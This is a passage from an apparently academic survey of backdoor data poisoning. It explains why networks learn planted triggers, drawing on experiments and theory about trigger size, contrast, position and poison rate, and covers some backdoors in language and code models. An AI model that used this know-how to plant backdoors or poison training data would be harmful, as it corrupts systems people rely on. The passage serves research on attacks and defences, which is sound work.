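Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before the $i$th, and $p_N$ is the final network. A feature is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples, however many training steps that takes.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one experiment, half the images came from each of two sources. One source coloured the lower digits green and the higher ones red, and the other did the reverse, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, a black and white pattern drawn from its source's bank of $K$ random patterns. A network that had memorised which patterns belonged to which source could combine the watermark with the colour to predict every label. The shape of the digit was a simpler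 cue, but it could give at most 85% accuracy because the researchers had flipped 15% of the labels.

The watermark's complexity depends on $K$, the number of patterns per source, since a network must learn all $2K$ patterns to use the watermark fully. With 50 patterns per source, networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on the shape of the digit. As the training set grew, they switched to the watermark gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change. Marty and colleagues varied $K$ from 1 to 100 and found that networks needed more data to switch when $K$ was larger. Across all their experiments, including some that varied how well a feature predicted the label, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

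With 50 patterns per source, each pattern appears in only 1% of the images, the same share as the white square. Networks can evidently learn patterns that rare when using them lowers the loss enough. A bank of patterns is harder to learn than a single pattern, so it matters that all poisoned images share one square. If each had a different random mark, the network would have to learn 500 marks, which is no easier than memorising 500 frogs.

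The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the theory predicts which of two features a network will rely on from the learning curves of the same kind of network trained on each feature alone. The experiment also used simple images and small networks with two hidden layers. Each pattern was rare, but every image had a watermark, so the experiment did not test a cue that is missing from 99% of the data.

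### Learning from one to three examples

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested such a cue by adding a fixed pattern to some training images of one class and leaving the labels correct, as in clean-label poisoning. They marked between 1 and 5,000 images in each of two 60,000-image datasets (handwritten digits and items of clothing), and between 1 and 1,000 in CIFAR-10. Three of the patterns were small and local. Three others covered the whole image with random noise, at increasing strengths.

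The spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the marked class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly after only one to three marked training images on all three datasets. By the bit count, no rule should save more bits than it takes to describe after only three examples, least of all when the labels are already right. But gradient descent doesn't require a net saving in bits. While the loss on a marked image is above zero, each step can put some weight on every feature that points to the right label, including the pattern.

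The score is much easier to raise than an attack success rate (ASR), because a rise from 0.05 to 0.16 counts even if the network still gives the right answer. When Yang and colleagues added the patterns to test images from other classes, the clearest drops in accuracy began at around 10 to 100 marked training images. The strongest patterns also lowered accuracy somewhat in networks trained without them, so part of the drop was not due to learning the patterns.

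Patterns that changed the image more tended to have higher average spurious scores. Yang and colleagues measured the change as the average Euclidean distance between the pixel values of an image and its marked copy. On CIFAR-10 this distance ranged from 0.84 for the smallest local pattern to 23.2 for the strongest noise. Its correlation with the average spurious score was 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on the digits and 0.84 on the clothing. These correlations rest on only a few patterns, and the larger ones were also more spread out, so the size of the change may not be the whole cause.

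Local patterns worked only on some architectures. Plain feedforward networks learned the largest pattern from fewer than 100 examples, and a small convolutional network needed slightly more. ResNets and VGG16, two deeper kinds of convolutional network, hardly learned it. Yet Tran and colleagues planted working backdoors with 250 relabelled images, some with a single altered pixel. The experiments differ in several ways, but the changed labels are a likely reason for the different results.

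Networks can also learn natural cues from a few examples. Yang and colleagues took photographs labelled by object and by setting, removed one setting (such as autumn) from the training set, and put back a few images that showed it with a single class of object. Ten such images made up less than 0.02% of the training set, but in five of nine trials they significantly increased how often the network assigned other objects in that setting to that class. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so it probably already had features for recognising the settings.

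Once learned, the correlations were hard to remove. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern, deleted the marked images from the training set and trained for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. The spurious scores stayed about the same. The remaining images did not contain the pattern, so training on them did not penalize the network for relying on it.

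The paper's mathematical model is a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its response to the pattern rises steeply as soon as the fraction of marked examples exceeds zero, if the pattern is large compared with the noise in the same direction. The equations also imply that, for small fractions, the weight on the pattern is proportional to the part of the label that the real features don't explain. That part may be small when the labels are correct, but it is as large as it can be when a frog is labelled "airplane".

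### A race between the trigger and the real features

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) analysed the dirty-label case in a two-layer network. Their theory helps explain why the loss on triggered images usually falls first, even when those images make up only 1% of the data and contribute little to the average loss.

In their model an image consists of patches. One patch contains a real feature, one of $K$ that are useful for the task, and the others contain noise. Each real feature therefore appears in only $1/K$ of the images. The attacker replaces a noise patch with a trigger $v$ in a fraction $\pi$ of the images and flips their labels. Let $g$ be the response to the trigger in the most responsive part of the network. Early in training it grows roughly as

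$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \pi\,\lVert v\rVert^2 g^2$$

where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the norm of the trigger. A larger trigger has two advantages: each poisoned image pushes harder on the weights, and the response starts from a higher value at random initialisation. The time that the network needs to learn the trigger is therefore proportional to $1/(\pi\lVert v\rVert^3)$. For a real feature $u$ it is proportional to $K/\lVert u\rVert^3$, as long as poisoned images are rare. The network learns the trigger first if

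$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^3}{\lVert u\rVert^3} \gg \frac{1}{\pi K}$$

If there were only one real feature, a trigger at a poison rate of 1% would have to be well over 4.6 times as large as that feature. If there were 100 real features, each would be as rare as the trigger, and the trigger would only need to be clearly larger than any one of them. So the relevant comparison may be between the square trigger and one particular view of an airplane's tail, rather than airplanes in general.

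The flipped labels matter most late in training. Once the network classifies clean images correctly, their loss is small and they hardly change the weights. If the response to frog features kept growing, the loss on the poisoned frogs would rise, and their gradients would push the response back down. Li and Liu prove that the network's response to the real features cannot outgrow its response to the trigger, so the trigger still determines the output when both are present. The proof covers two classes and assumes that the trigger and the real features are orthogonal (they share no component), that each patch has far more dimensions than there are training images, and that the trigger is large enough for its poison rate.

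Li and Liu trained networks to tell two classes apart, zeros from fives in MNIST and airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger. With 4,000 MNIST images, the attack success rate was 1% for 80 poisoned images, 86% for 120 and 96% for 160. This jump is what one would expect if learning a rule is worthwhile only above a certain number of examples, though that number differed across training set sizes. The results do not show whether the networks memorised the 80 poisoned images or failed to fit their labels.

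A higher poison rate made the network learn the trigger faster, although the final attack success rate (ASR) had little room to rise. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% increased the final ASR only from 98.7% to 100%. The ASR took 24 epochs to reach and remain above 95% at the 1% rate, but only one at the 10% rate.

### When the real features already explain the label

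Clean-label poisoning removes the contradiction between the image and its label, since features such as wings already explain the label. *Narcissus* (2022) accordingly describes a trigger as easy to learn when nothing else in the image indicates the target class. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) apply the same reasoning to text in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*.

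As an illustration, if a model that has not learned the trigger gives an ordinary airplane the right label with probability 0.99, learning the square saves 0.0145 bits on that image. The total savings would exceed the rule's 300 bits only after about 20,700 such airplanes, and the dataset has 5,000. For an unusual airplane that the model recognises with probability 0.3, learning the square saves 1.7 bits, so 173 such images would be enough.

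Measured differences are smaller but go the same way. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports that clean-label poisoning needed about three times the poison rate of dirty-label poisoning to reach the same attack success rate on one dataset, and twice the rate on two others. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), three earlier attacks that work for several target labels all failed when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, even at a poison rate of 10%.

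The real features also fit the label better in some images of a class than in others. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tested whether this matters, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. It held the trigger, the number of poisoned images and the target class fixed, and reports a higher attack success rate when the poisoned images were harder for a network to learn. Because only the competition from the real features changed, this is better evidence than a comparison between two different attacks.

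Still, some clean-label attacks reach an ASR above 50% with 500 images, even though by the bit count, using the square saves almost nothing on an ordinary airplane. But the bit count compares fully trained models. Early in training, the network doesn't yet recognise airplanes with probability 0.99, so using the square can lower the loss on them, and the network may keep whatever weight it gives the square at that stage.

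In *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of competition into a general hypothesis that how easily a model learns a trigger depends on the other features of the examples that contain it. They study prompt-based learning, in which a language model classifies a text by filling in a blank in a template, such as "This is a ___ film". Their trigger is an ordinary prompt that asks about the sentiment of the sentence that follows.

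They first examined an existing clean-label attack on a model that classifies film reviews. The full trigger had an attack success rate of 99.8%, but almost any similar wording also worked. Leaving out part of the question gave between 78% and 99%, and a differently phrased instruction gave 97%. A model without the backdoor assigned the target label in at most about 11% of cases. The backdoored model had learned a looser rule than the attacker's, roughly "a request about sentiment".

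Xie and colleagues then added fragments of the trigger question to clean examples of every class, so that only the complete trigger predicted the target label. Fragments then set off the backdoor less than 15% of the time at poison rates up to 5%. But at poison rates of 0.5% to 2%, the attack success rate of the complete trigger fell to about 20%. The complete trigger predicted its label as well as before, so its predictivity cannot explain the fall. The looser rule no longer worked, and the model needed more examples to learn the exact one.

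Xie and colleagues designed an attack around their hypothesis. It had a high ASR at low poison rates, with few false activations, across four datasets and three models. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the attack changed both the trigger and the examples that contained it. *Wicked Oddities* changed only the examples, so its result isolates the contrast better. Both results suggest that premise 2 of the shortcut explanation, that the trigger is simpler than the features of the real task, is incomplete, because the same trigger can be easy to learn on one set of images and hard to learn on another.

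### Trigger-like words in clean code

If a network can learn a rule from a few examples that happen to share a pattern, some rules of this kind should arise without an attacker. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for such rules in code language models trained on unpoisoned data. They used a program that tries different names for variables and functions until one pushes the model towards a chosen output. In one case, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in the results for the query "Read credentials from file".

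For models that detect faulty code, the triggers that the search found had attack success rates (ASRs) ranging from 3% on one model to 74% on another, while two planted backdoors came close to 100% on all the models tested. For code summarization, most of the ASRs were below 15%.

Chen and colleagues suspected biased training data. For each token, they calculated the share of its occurrences that came with the target label, and they called the token biased if this share was more than 3 standard deviations above the average for all tokens. Every trigger they examined for code search and summaries contained at least one biased token; the share for "filename" was 6.5 standard deviations above the average. This match alone is weak evidence, because a search for whatever moves the model towards a label might be expected to pick tokens associated with that label. Removing tokens from the triggers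 was a better test. Removing the biased token made a trigger much weaker, while removing one of the others usually made little difference.

The five most biased tokens, however, worked only slightly better as triggers than five random tokens, so biased tokens alone were not enough. Triggers carried over better between different models trained on the same data than between copies of one model trained on different data, which again suggests the data matter. Changing the batch size, learning rate and five other training settings had little effect in the one task where Chen and colleagues tried it.

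The natural triggers therefore resemble planted ones in their origin, which fits the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues that a trigger is one more feature of the data. But the two differ inside the model. In CodeBERT, one of the models, a planted trigger shifted the last layer's representation of a piece of code by 7.8 units, against 2.8 for a natural one. Examples with planted triggers formed a separate cluster, while those with natural triggers stayed mixed in with ordinary code. A token like "filename" also appears in many programs without the target label, so its link to the label is only statistical. A planted trigger has no such counterexamples, and when the labels have been changed, it is often the only thing in the input that explains the output.

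## Trigger size, contrast, colour and position

Two triggers that appear on the same images with the same labels predict the label equally well and compete with the same real features, so any difference in how readily a network learns them must come from the patterns themselves or their position in the image. Researchers have measured such differences mostly with small patches, changing one property at a time.

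### Small squares on pretrained networks

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers, most of them with a solid square as the trigger. The square's sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, so the largest covered 0.64% of the image. It was black, white or medium green and sat in one of the four corners or in the middle. The attack was dirty-label, with poison rates from 0.5% to 2%. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

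Size often determined whether the attack worked. With a black square in the bottom-right corner and a poison rate of 1%, the ASR of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from about 40% to over 90% when the side of the square grew from 6% to 8%. Enlarging a square in the top-right corner raised GoogLeNet's ASR from around 10%, roughly the level without a backdoor, to over 80%. The poison rate could affect the ASR heavily when the square was small, but it made little difference with the largest square. Abad and colleagues varied both the square's area and the poison rate fourfold, and conclude that size matters more than poison rate.

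The effects of colour and position depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Square in a corner | Square in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White works, black mostly fails | Black and white mostly fail below 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Works in many settings, better when larger | Black and white mostly fail below 8%, green works |
| TinyImageNet | ASR mostly near 0%, up to 40% for a large green square | All three colours work, green best |

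No colour or position was best in every case. Abad and colleagues note that the subjects of TinyImageNet photographs are often off-centre, unlike those of MNIST and CIFAR-10. A square in the middle is therefore less likely to overlap the subject, but that does not explain why squares in the corners fail.

The experiment's design may matter more than any of these results, because the networks had already been trained on ImageNet and Abad and colleagues froze nearly all of their layers. In three of the four architectures, only the final layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal activity, could change. Such a network can only put new weights on features it learned from ordinary photographs, rather than develop a new detector for a white square, so the ASR shows how strongly those existing features respond to the square. ResNet and GoogLeNet also average each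 feature over the whole image before the final layer. A square that covers less than 1% of the image has to produce a strong response to shift that average, which may be why a slightly larger one made such a difference.

The fourth architecture, AlexNet, had an ASR of nearly 0% when only its final layer was trainable. When Abad and colleagues unfroze it layer by layer, the ASR rose sharply once all three fully connected layers were trainable. They infer that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from unfreezing pretrained layers rather than from training networks with random initial weights.

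### Contrast with the background

The black square fails as a trigger on MNIST because it barely predicts the label, so it lacks the predictivity that premise 1 of the shortcut explanation requires. MNIST digits are light on a black background, and nearly every clean image already has a black square in the corner. The failure is therefore not clear evidence that low contrast makes a trigger less available.

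Other comparisons separate the two better. On CIFAR-10, with a 4% square and a poison rate of 0.5%, GoogLeNet's ASR was about 10% for a black square and almost 90% for a white one. Those two squares were in different corners, but small white squares also had a higher ASR than black ones when both were in the top right.

Making a trigger more transparent lowers its contrast without changing its position or pattern. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of eight attacks, reports that transparency had a larger effect on attack success rate (ASR) than size did. On CIFAR-10, a three-by-three BadNets patch had an ASR of about 94% when opaque and 72% when 80% transparent. At 80% transparency, growing the trigger from two-by-two to five-by-five pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10%.

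The same comparison includes a test on ten classes of ImageNet in which the larger patch was also fainter. An opaque three-by-three patch reached 90%, while a seven-by-seven patch that was 80% transparent reached 11.4%, about chance level. If the two patches had similar colours, the total change to the pixels was nearly the same, because changing 49 pixels by a fifth is equivalent to changing 9.8 pixels fully, and the opaque patch changed nine. But the Euclidean distance between the clean and the triggered image, which squares each change before adding, was about twice as large for the opaque patch. Yang and colleagues found that this distance tracked how readily networks learned rare patterns, and a concentrated change seems to matter more here too. Of the seven attacks tested with the larger, fainter patch, only one still worked, and it optimises the trigger and the network together.

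Contrast also depends on how much the background normally varies. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) measures the change that a trigger makes to each input value $x_i$ in standard deviations:

$$r_i = \frac{|x_i' - x_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i'$ is the value with the trigger and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that value across the data. A corner pixel in MNIST hardly varies, so turning it white is a very large change by this measure. A central pixel is white in many digits and black in many others, so neither a white nor a black square there stands out. This agrees with what Abad and colleagues found on MNIST. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives the same effect in a mathematical model of poisoned training, where the classifier is most sensitive to a trigger along the directions in which clean data vary least.

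A trigger's effectiveness evidently depends on more than low variance. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) compared a sine wave, two kinds of square, and a trigger built from the directions in which a dataset varies least. According to Abad and colleagues, the square was the most effective. However, the low-variance pattern was a faint overlay on the whole image and the square was opaque, so the square's greater strength may have outweighed its less favourable direction.

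### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues offer a way to see how size and contrast affect learning itself. They train a classifier on clean and poisoned examples but give the poisoned ones an adjustable weight $\beta$:

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w \; L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The term $\Omega(w)$ penalises complicated classifiers, such as those with large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta=0$ the poisoned examples have no effect on training, and at $\beta=1$ they count as much as any others. For each $\beta$, the researchers measure the loss $L$ on triggered test images, treating the attacker's label as correct. Plotting this loss against $\beta$ gives the backdoor learning curve. If the curve drops steeply near $\beta=0$, a small $\beta$ is enough to plant the backdoor.

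To summarise the steepness at the start, they take the slope $s$ of the curve at $\beta=0$ and rescale it:

$$\theta = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan(-s)$$

The result is 0 if the loss doesn't change and approaches 1 if it falls very fast. For simple classifiers they can calculate the slope without training on the poisoned data. At $\beta=0$ the weights sit at the minimum of the clean loss and the penalty. A small weight on the poisoned examples pushes them away from it until the curvature of the loss, a matrix $H$, balances the push:

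$$\frac{dw^*}{d\beta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

The weights move furthest in the directions where the loss is flattest, which may explain why both contrast and regularisation matter. Suppose a linear classifier takes MNIST pixels as input. If a corner pixel is black in every clean image, its weight does not affect how those images are classified. Only the penalty $\lambda$ constrains that weight, so training on images with a white patch in the corner can change it easily. Changing the weight on a central pixel would disturb the classification of ordinary digits.

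Cinà and colleagues used pairs of classes, such as sevens and ones or airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images for each pair. They doubled the side of the patch, from three to six pixels on the digits and from eight to sixteen on CIFAR-10. On photographs of trucks and tench (a fish), they instead increased the visibility of a pattern covering the whole image. Both changes made the curves steeper, especially for flexible classifiers. So did a higher poison rate and weaker regularisation. Strongly regularised classifiers learned the backdoor slowly even when many examples were poisoned.

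The linear classifiers tested had to grow larger weights to learn the backdoor, while a flexible nonlinear one could learn it without becoming more complex. The objection that a backdoor makes the learned rule longer is therefore weaker for a network with spare capacity.

The slope does not determine the final ASR. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 for 10 epochs on ten classes of photographs. Undoing the arctangent in their results shows that with 5% of the images poisoned, the loss on triggered test images fell by about 1.4 at $\beta = 0.01$, 5.0 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.5 at $\beta = 1$. Most of the fall had occurred by $\beta = 0.1$, where each poisoned example has a tenth of its normal weight, yet the ASR at full weight was only 42%. With 15% of the images poisoned, the slope estimated at $\beta = 0.01$ was the same to four decimal places, but the final ASR was 88%.

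A steep curve means that little poisoning is needed. One would expect such a trigger to be learned early as well, but $\beta$ does not measure when a trigger is learned, because each point on the curve comes from a classifier that has finished training.

### What the training loss adds

Loss curves recorded during training show when a network learns the trigger. Wu and colleagues found that networks learned stronger triggers faster. Those runs kept the poison rate at 10% and varied only the strength of two triggers that cover the whole image, so they link contrast directly to learning speed. Among the nine attacks that Li and colleagues compared, the loss on poisoned examples also tended to fall faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate, but those attacks differ in much more than strength.

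Wu and colleagues also examined the gradients, which determine how each example adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, the gradients of poisoned examples were larger than those of clean examples and more similar in direction. They attribute this to the labels, since all poisoned examples push the network towards one class while clean examples push it towards ten. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the poisoned examples' gradients were still similar in direction, but there were too few of them for their combined effect to dominate. By this account, part of the speed of backdoor learning comes from the shared label and does not depend on the trigger's appearance.

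A clean-label attack in the same benchmark shows that the order of learning can change abruptly with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues applied a defence that collects the training images with the lowest loss early in training. None of the first 500 images it collected had the trigger when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, but all 500 did when 10% was poisoned. A clean-label attack on one class can use only that class's 5,000 images, which are 10% of the training set. At the 10% rate, every image in the class would therefore carry the trigger, and the network could identify all of them from the trigger alone.

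That would also fit the network's accuracy on a sample of clean images before any defence, which was 99% at the lower poison rate and 92% at the higher one. At the higher rate, the network may have had trouble recognising one class in ten without the trigger. Further training on these clean images weakened the backdoor much more at that rate. Without a defence, ASR in the benchmark mostly rose as the poison rate increased from 0.1% to 10%, but a network that learns a trigger faster does not necessarily keep it longer.

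### The same patch in another place

A learned patch usually doesn't work in every position, even though each filter in a convolutional network scans the whole image. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that shifting a patch by two or three pixels at test time lowered the ASR from 100% to below 50%. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a three-by-three patch in a fixed place, then tested the patch in all 900 possible positions. The average ASR was about 10%, because the backdoor worked only where the patch had been in training.

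Wu and colleagues found a partial exception in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where a patch learned in the top-left corner also worked in the top-right corner but not at the bottom. Random mirroring, a common form of augmentation, may have caused this by moving the patch from left to right in some training images. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Description length does not easily explain these results. "A white square anywhere means airplane" is a shorter rule than "a white square in this corner means airplane", because specifying one of the roughly 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10 bits. The rule without a position would misfire on any clean photograph that contains such a square, and encoding those errors might take as many bits as omitting the position saves. Still, the networks learned something closer to a weighted sum of particular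 pixels, which is the easiest version to decode linearly.

Changes in strength are less disruptive than changes in position. The trigger in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* had only two pixel values, 0 (black) and 128 (medium grey). Darkening the grey pixels at test time reduced the ASR sharply, while brightening them had no effect. In Wu and colleagues' tests with faint overlays, triggers stronger than those used in training also generally worked, while weaker ones often failed. Networks that learned from a weak trigger responded to a wider range of strengths.

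Vision transformers divide an image into a grid of squares and combine information from all of them, so a trigger's position could matter less. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on ImageNet with a 16-by-16-pixel trigger in the middle of the poisoned images, then tested the trigger in all 196 squares of the grid. The average ASR was 79.76% when they added the pattern to the pixels underneath and 99.30% when they replaced those pixels with a much stronger version. With the pattern and training position fixed, making the added trigger eight times as strong raised the average from 67.01% to 98.89%. ASR was lowest in the corners, and a faint trigger learned in the top-left corner worked well only in that corner's row and column.

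The architecture may not be the only reason for the difference, because the transformer was also pretrained and used larger images and a different dataset. In a later comparison in the same paper, a BadNets patch on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 99.67% in its original position but averaged 14.54% over all positions. Self-attention allows a trigger to work in other positions but does not guarantee that it will.

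The results above all concern patches that move after training. When the patch is in the same place in training and testing, its position seems to matter less in other recent attacks than it did for Abad and colleagues. *BadBone* (2026) attacks pretrained image networks that other people then adapt. Its patch raised the misclassification rate over the baseline by 42.02% in the centre and by 41.50% in the corner. The attack in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) worked at every combination of six positions and four sizes, from 15 to 30 pixels a side. *BadBone* uses a specially designed training loss, so its result may not apply to an attacker who can only alter data.

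In *BadBone*, larger patches raised the ASR to as much as 98%. They also disturb an unpoisoned network, whose baseline ASR was 13.46% with a patch of size 5 and 17.02% with one of size 10, so a small part of a larger patch's advantage does not come from learning.

### Plain and multi-coloured patches

If networks learned triggers because they are simple patterns, a single-coloured square should be easier to learn than a multi-coloured one of the same size. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in object detectors, which are networks that locate and name the objects in an image. The trigger was a small blue, green, red, yellow or multi-coloured square on a traffic sign. One attack made the detector misname the sign, and the other made it miss the sign.

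The ASR for wrong names was 93–98% on one detector and 90–97% on the other. For missed signs, the ranges were 84–96% and 92–99%. Plain blue had the lowest ASR in all four comparisons, below the multi-coloured square. Red and yellow also did well, although the researchers had chosen them partly because they blend into many traffic signs, so these results show no clear advantage for contrast either. In the attack that changed names, the multi-coloured square lowered one detector's score for finding and naming objects in clean images from 53.5 to 49.3. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that a detailed pattern is hard to resolve at such a small size.

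The test by Dunnett and colleagues was lenient because it used pretrained detectors, a poison rate of 50% and an extra penalty in the training loss whenever the detector recognised a sign with the trigger on it. Under these conditions, a network may learn almost any visible pattern.

*Follow My Eyes* (2026) attacks a model that predicts where a person will look when searching for an object. It measures ASR as the percentage fall in successful searches when the trigger is present. At a poison rate of 10%, the ASR was 57.0% with a smaller patch, 59.1% with a circular one, 63.3% with one in the bottom-right corner and 64.1% with a yellow one. The differences are modest, and the ASRs are too far below 100% for a ceiling effect to be the reason.

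Even so, if complexity is measured by description length, it should not matter much in these experiments. A solid three-by-three square has one colour, which takes 24 bits to state, while nine random colours take 216. In the earlier calculation for the white square, the rule saved 6.6 bits per poisoned example, so about 29 more examples would offset the extra 192 bits. With hundreds or thousands of poisoned images, either pattern saves many more bits than it takes to describe, and the final ASR should be about the same. A difference would be easier to see with a few dozen poisoned images, or in the number of training steps each pattern takes.

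The experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest to such a test, and its result doesn't fit an explanation based on description length. Networks needed fewer examples to respond to the strongest noise pattern than to the small patches, although the noise takes far more bits to specify. The noise's large amplitude seems to have mattered more than its description length.

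## Trigger strength against the number of poisoned examples

An attacker can make a trigger easier to learn by putting it in more training examples or by making it change each input more. The experiments with patches suggest that one can partly replace the other, but they do not show how much of one makes up for less of the other. Two mathematical models from 2026 give a way to calculate this, at least for very small classifiers. Experiments on language models raise the related question of whether a backdoor depends on the poison rate or the poison count.

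### One neuron and three clouds of data

Seddik and Seddik solved a model with two equally sized classes of inputs. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, one centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class's points by $\alpha v$ and gives them the other class's label. The unit vector $v$ is the trigger pattern, and $\alpha$ is the trigger strength. The poisoned points form a third cloud in the training data. Because the attacker poisons only one of the two classes, the poison rate over the whole dataset is $\pi/2$.

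The classifier is a single neuron whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{q}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is half the curvature $q$ times the square of the input's component along a direction $u$. Seddik and Seddik compare two versions. In one, $q$ is zero, which represents a network whose internal features stay fixed during training. In the other, $u$ points towards the trigger (adjusted for the shape of the clouds) and training also sets $q$, which represents a network that learns new features.

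How the required strength depends on $\pi$ follows from how often $\alpha$ enters the calculation. In the linear version, the poisoned cloud pulls the weights towards the trigger direction. The pull grows with the share of poisoned points and with their distance from the others, so the weight on the trigger is proportional to $\pi\alpha$. At test time the trigger moves an input by $\alpha$ again, which changes the output by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. To keep the ASR constant, $\pi\alpha^2$ must stay constant, so

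$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

With feature learning, the neuron squares the trigger before weighing it. A trigger of strength $\alpha$ produces a signal of about $\alpha^2$, training sets a curvature proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the test input multiplies this by $\alpha^2$ once more. The result is $\pi\alpha^4$, and therefore

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

Seddik and Seddik call the smallest sufficient $\alpha$ at each $\pi$ the budget curve. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and for very small $\pi$, they find that

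$$\text{ASR} \approx \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,r\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $S$ is the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, measured relative to the spread of the data. The quantity $r$ rises from 0 to 1 as the trigger gets stronger:

$$r_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\pi\alpha^2T^2}{\pi\alpha^2T^2+2}, \qquad r_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{\pi\alpha^4T^4}{\pi\alpha^4T^4+4}$$

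$T$ is the size of the trigger direction $v$, again relative to the spread of the data. Suppose that $S = 1.5$, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, and $T = 1$. An ASR of 90% then requires $r$ to be about 0.76, and solving for $\alpha$ gives:

| Share of the source class poisoned | Strength needed, fixed features | Strength needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

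These figures are least accurate at 1%, where the exact equations put the requirement for learned features nearer 8 than 6.

No trigger, however strong, can push $r$ above 1, so the ASR in this example cannot exceed 98.5%. Some inputs lie so far on their own side of the boundary that the learned detector does not outweigh their real features. The 98.5% limit is the same with and without feature learning.

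None of these formulas includes a measure of how complicated the pattern $v$ looks, so they give the same result for a white square and a patch of random colours if the two have the same strength and the same $T$. This agrees with the small differences between plain and multi-coloured squares in the experiments on object detectors.

The feature $u$ was fixed at the trigger in advance, but it needs to match the trigger only roughly. The quadratic term becomes the easier route for the attacker once $u$ captures more than about $\pi^{1/4}$ of the trigger, which is 32% at $\pi=1\%$ and 10% at $\pi=0.01\%$. A random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically capture only about 2%. When Seddik and Seddik let gradient descent choose $u$ along with everything else, at $\pi=10\%$, $u$ captured 95% of a trigger of strength 4 and 64% of one of strength 16.

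### Checks on three image datasets

To compare the theory with images, Seddik and Seddik used pairs of classes from three datasets: threes and eights from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated the centres and covariance of each pair and drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian clouds that matched them. For values of $\pi$ from 1% to 36%, they then searched for the trigger strength that gave an ASR of 60% or 90%. On logarithmic axes, the fitted slopes were about $-1/4$ with feature learning and $-1/2$ without it.

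This shows that the formulas still work with a limited sample and a realistic covariance, but leaves open whether they work for photographs, because the points came from the kind of distribution the theory assumes.

At $\pi = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 1$, the reported ASR on MNIST was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. On CIFAR-10 it was 53% with feature learning and 33% without it, and at $\alpha = 3$ it was 97% and 28%. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85% on MNIST, although the theory predicts that it should be nearly the same. The two versions must therefore have differed in something besides the trigger detector, and that difference may account for part of the gap in ASR.

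Seddik and Seddik also compared two full neural networks, one with nearly frozen features and one that learned its features. A weaker trigger was enough for the network that learned its features at every value of $\pi$, on synthetic data and on all three image datasets. This is better evidence that feature learning reduces the trigger strength required, though it does not establish the exponent of $-1/4$ for networks in general.

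The budget curve concerns final ASR. The nearest equivalent for speed comes from Li and Liu's analysis of how quickly a network learns the trigger compared with the real features, in which the time needed to learn a trigger is proportional to $1/(\pi\lVert v\rVert^3)$. Under this scaling, an attacker who cuts the poison rate a hundredfold must make the trigger about 4.6 times as large for the network to learn it in the same number of steps.

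### When a stronger trigger makes a weaker attack

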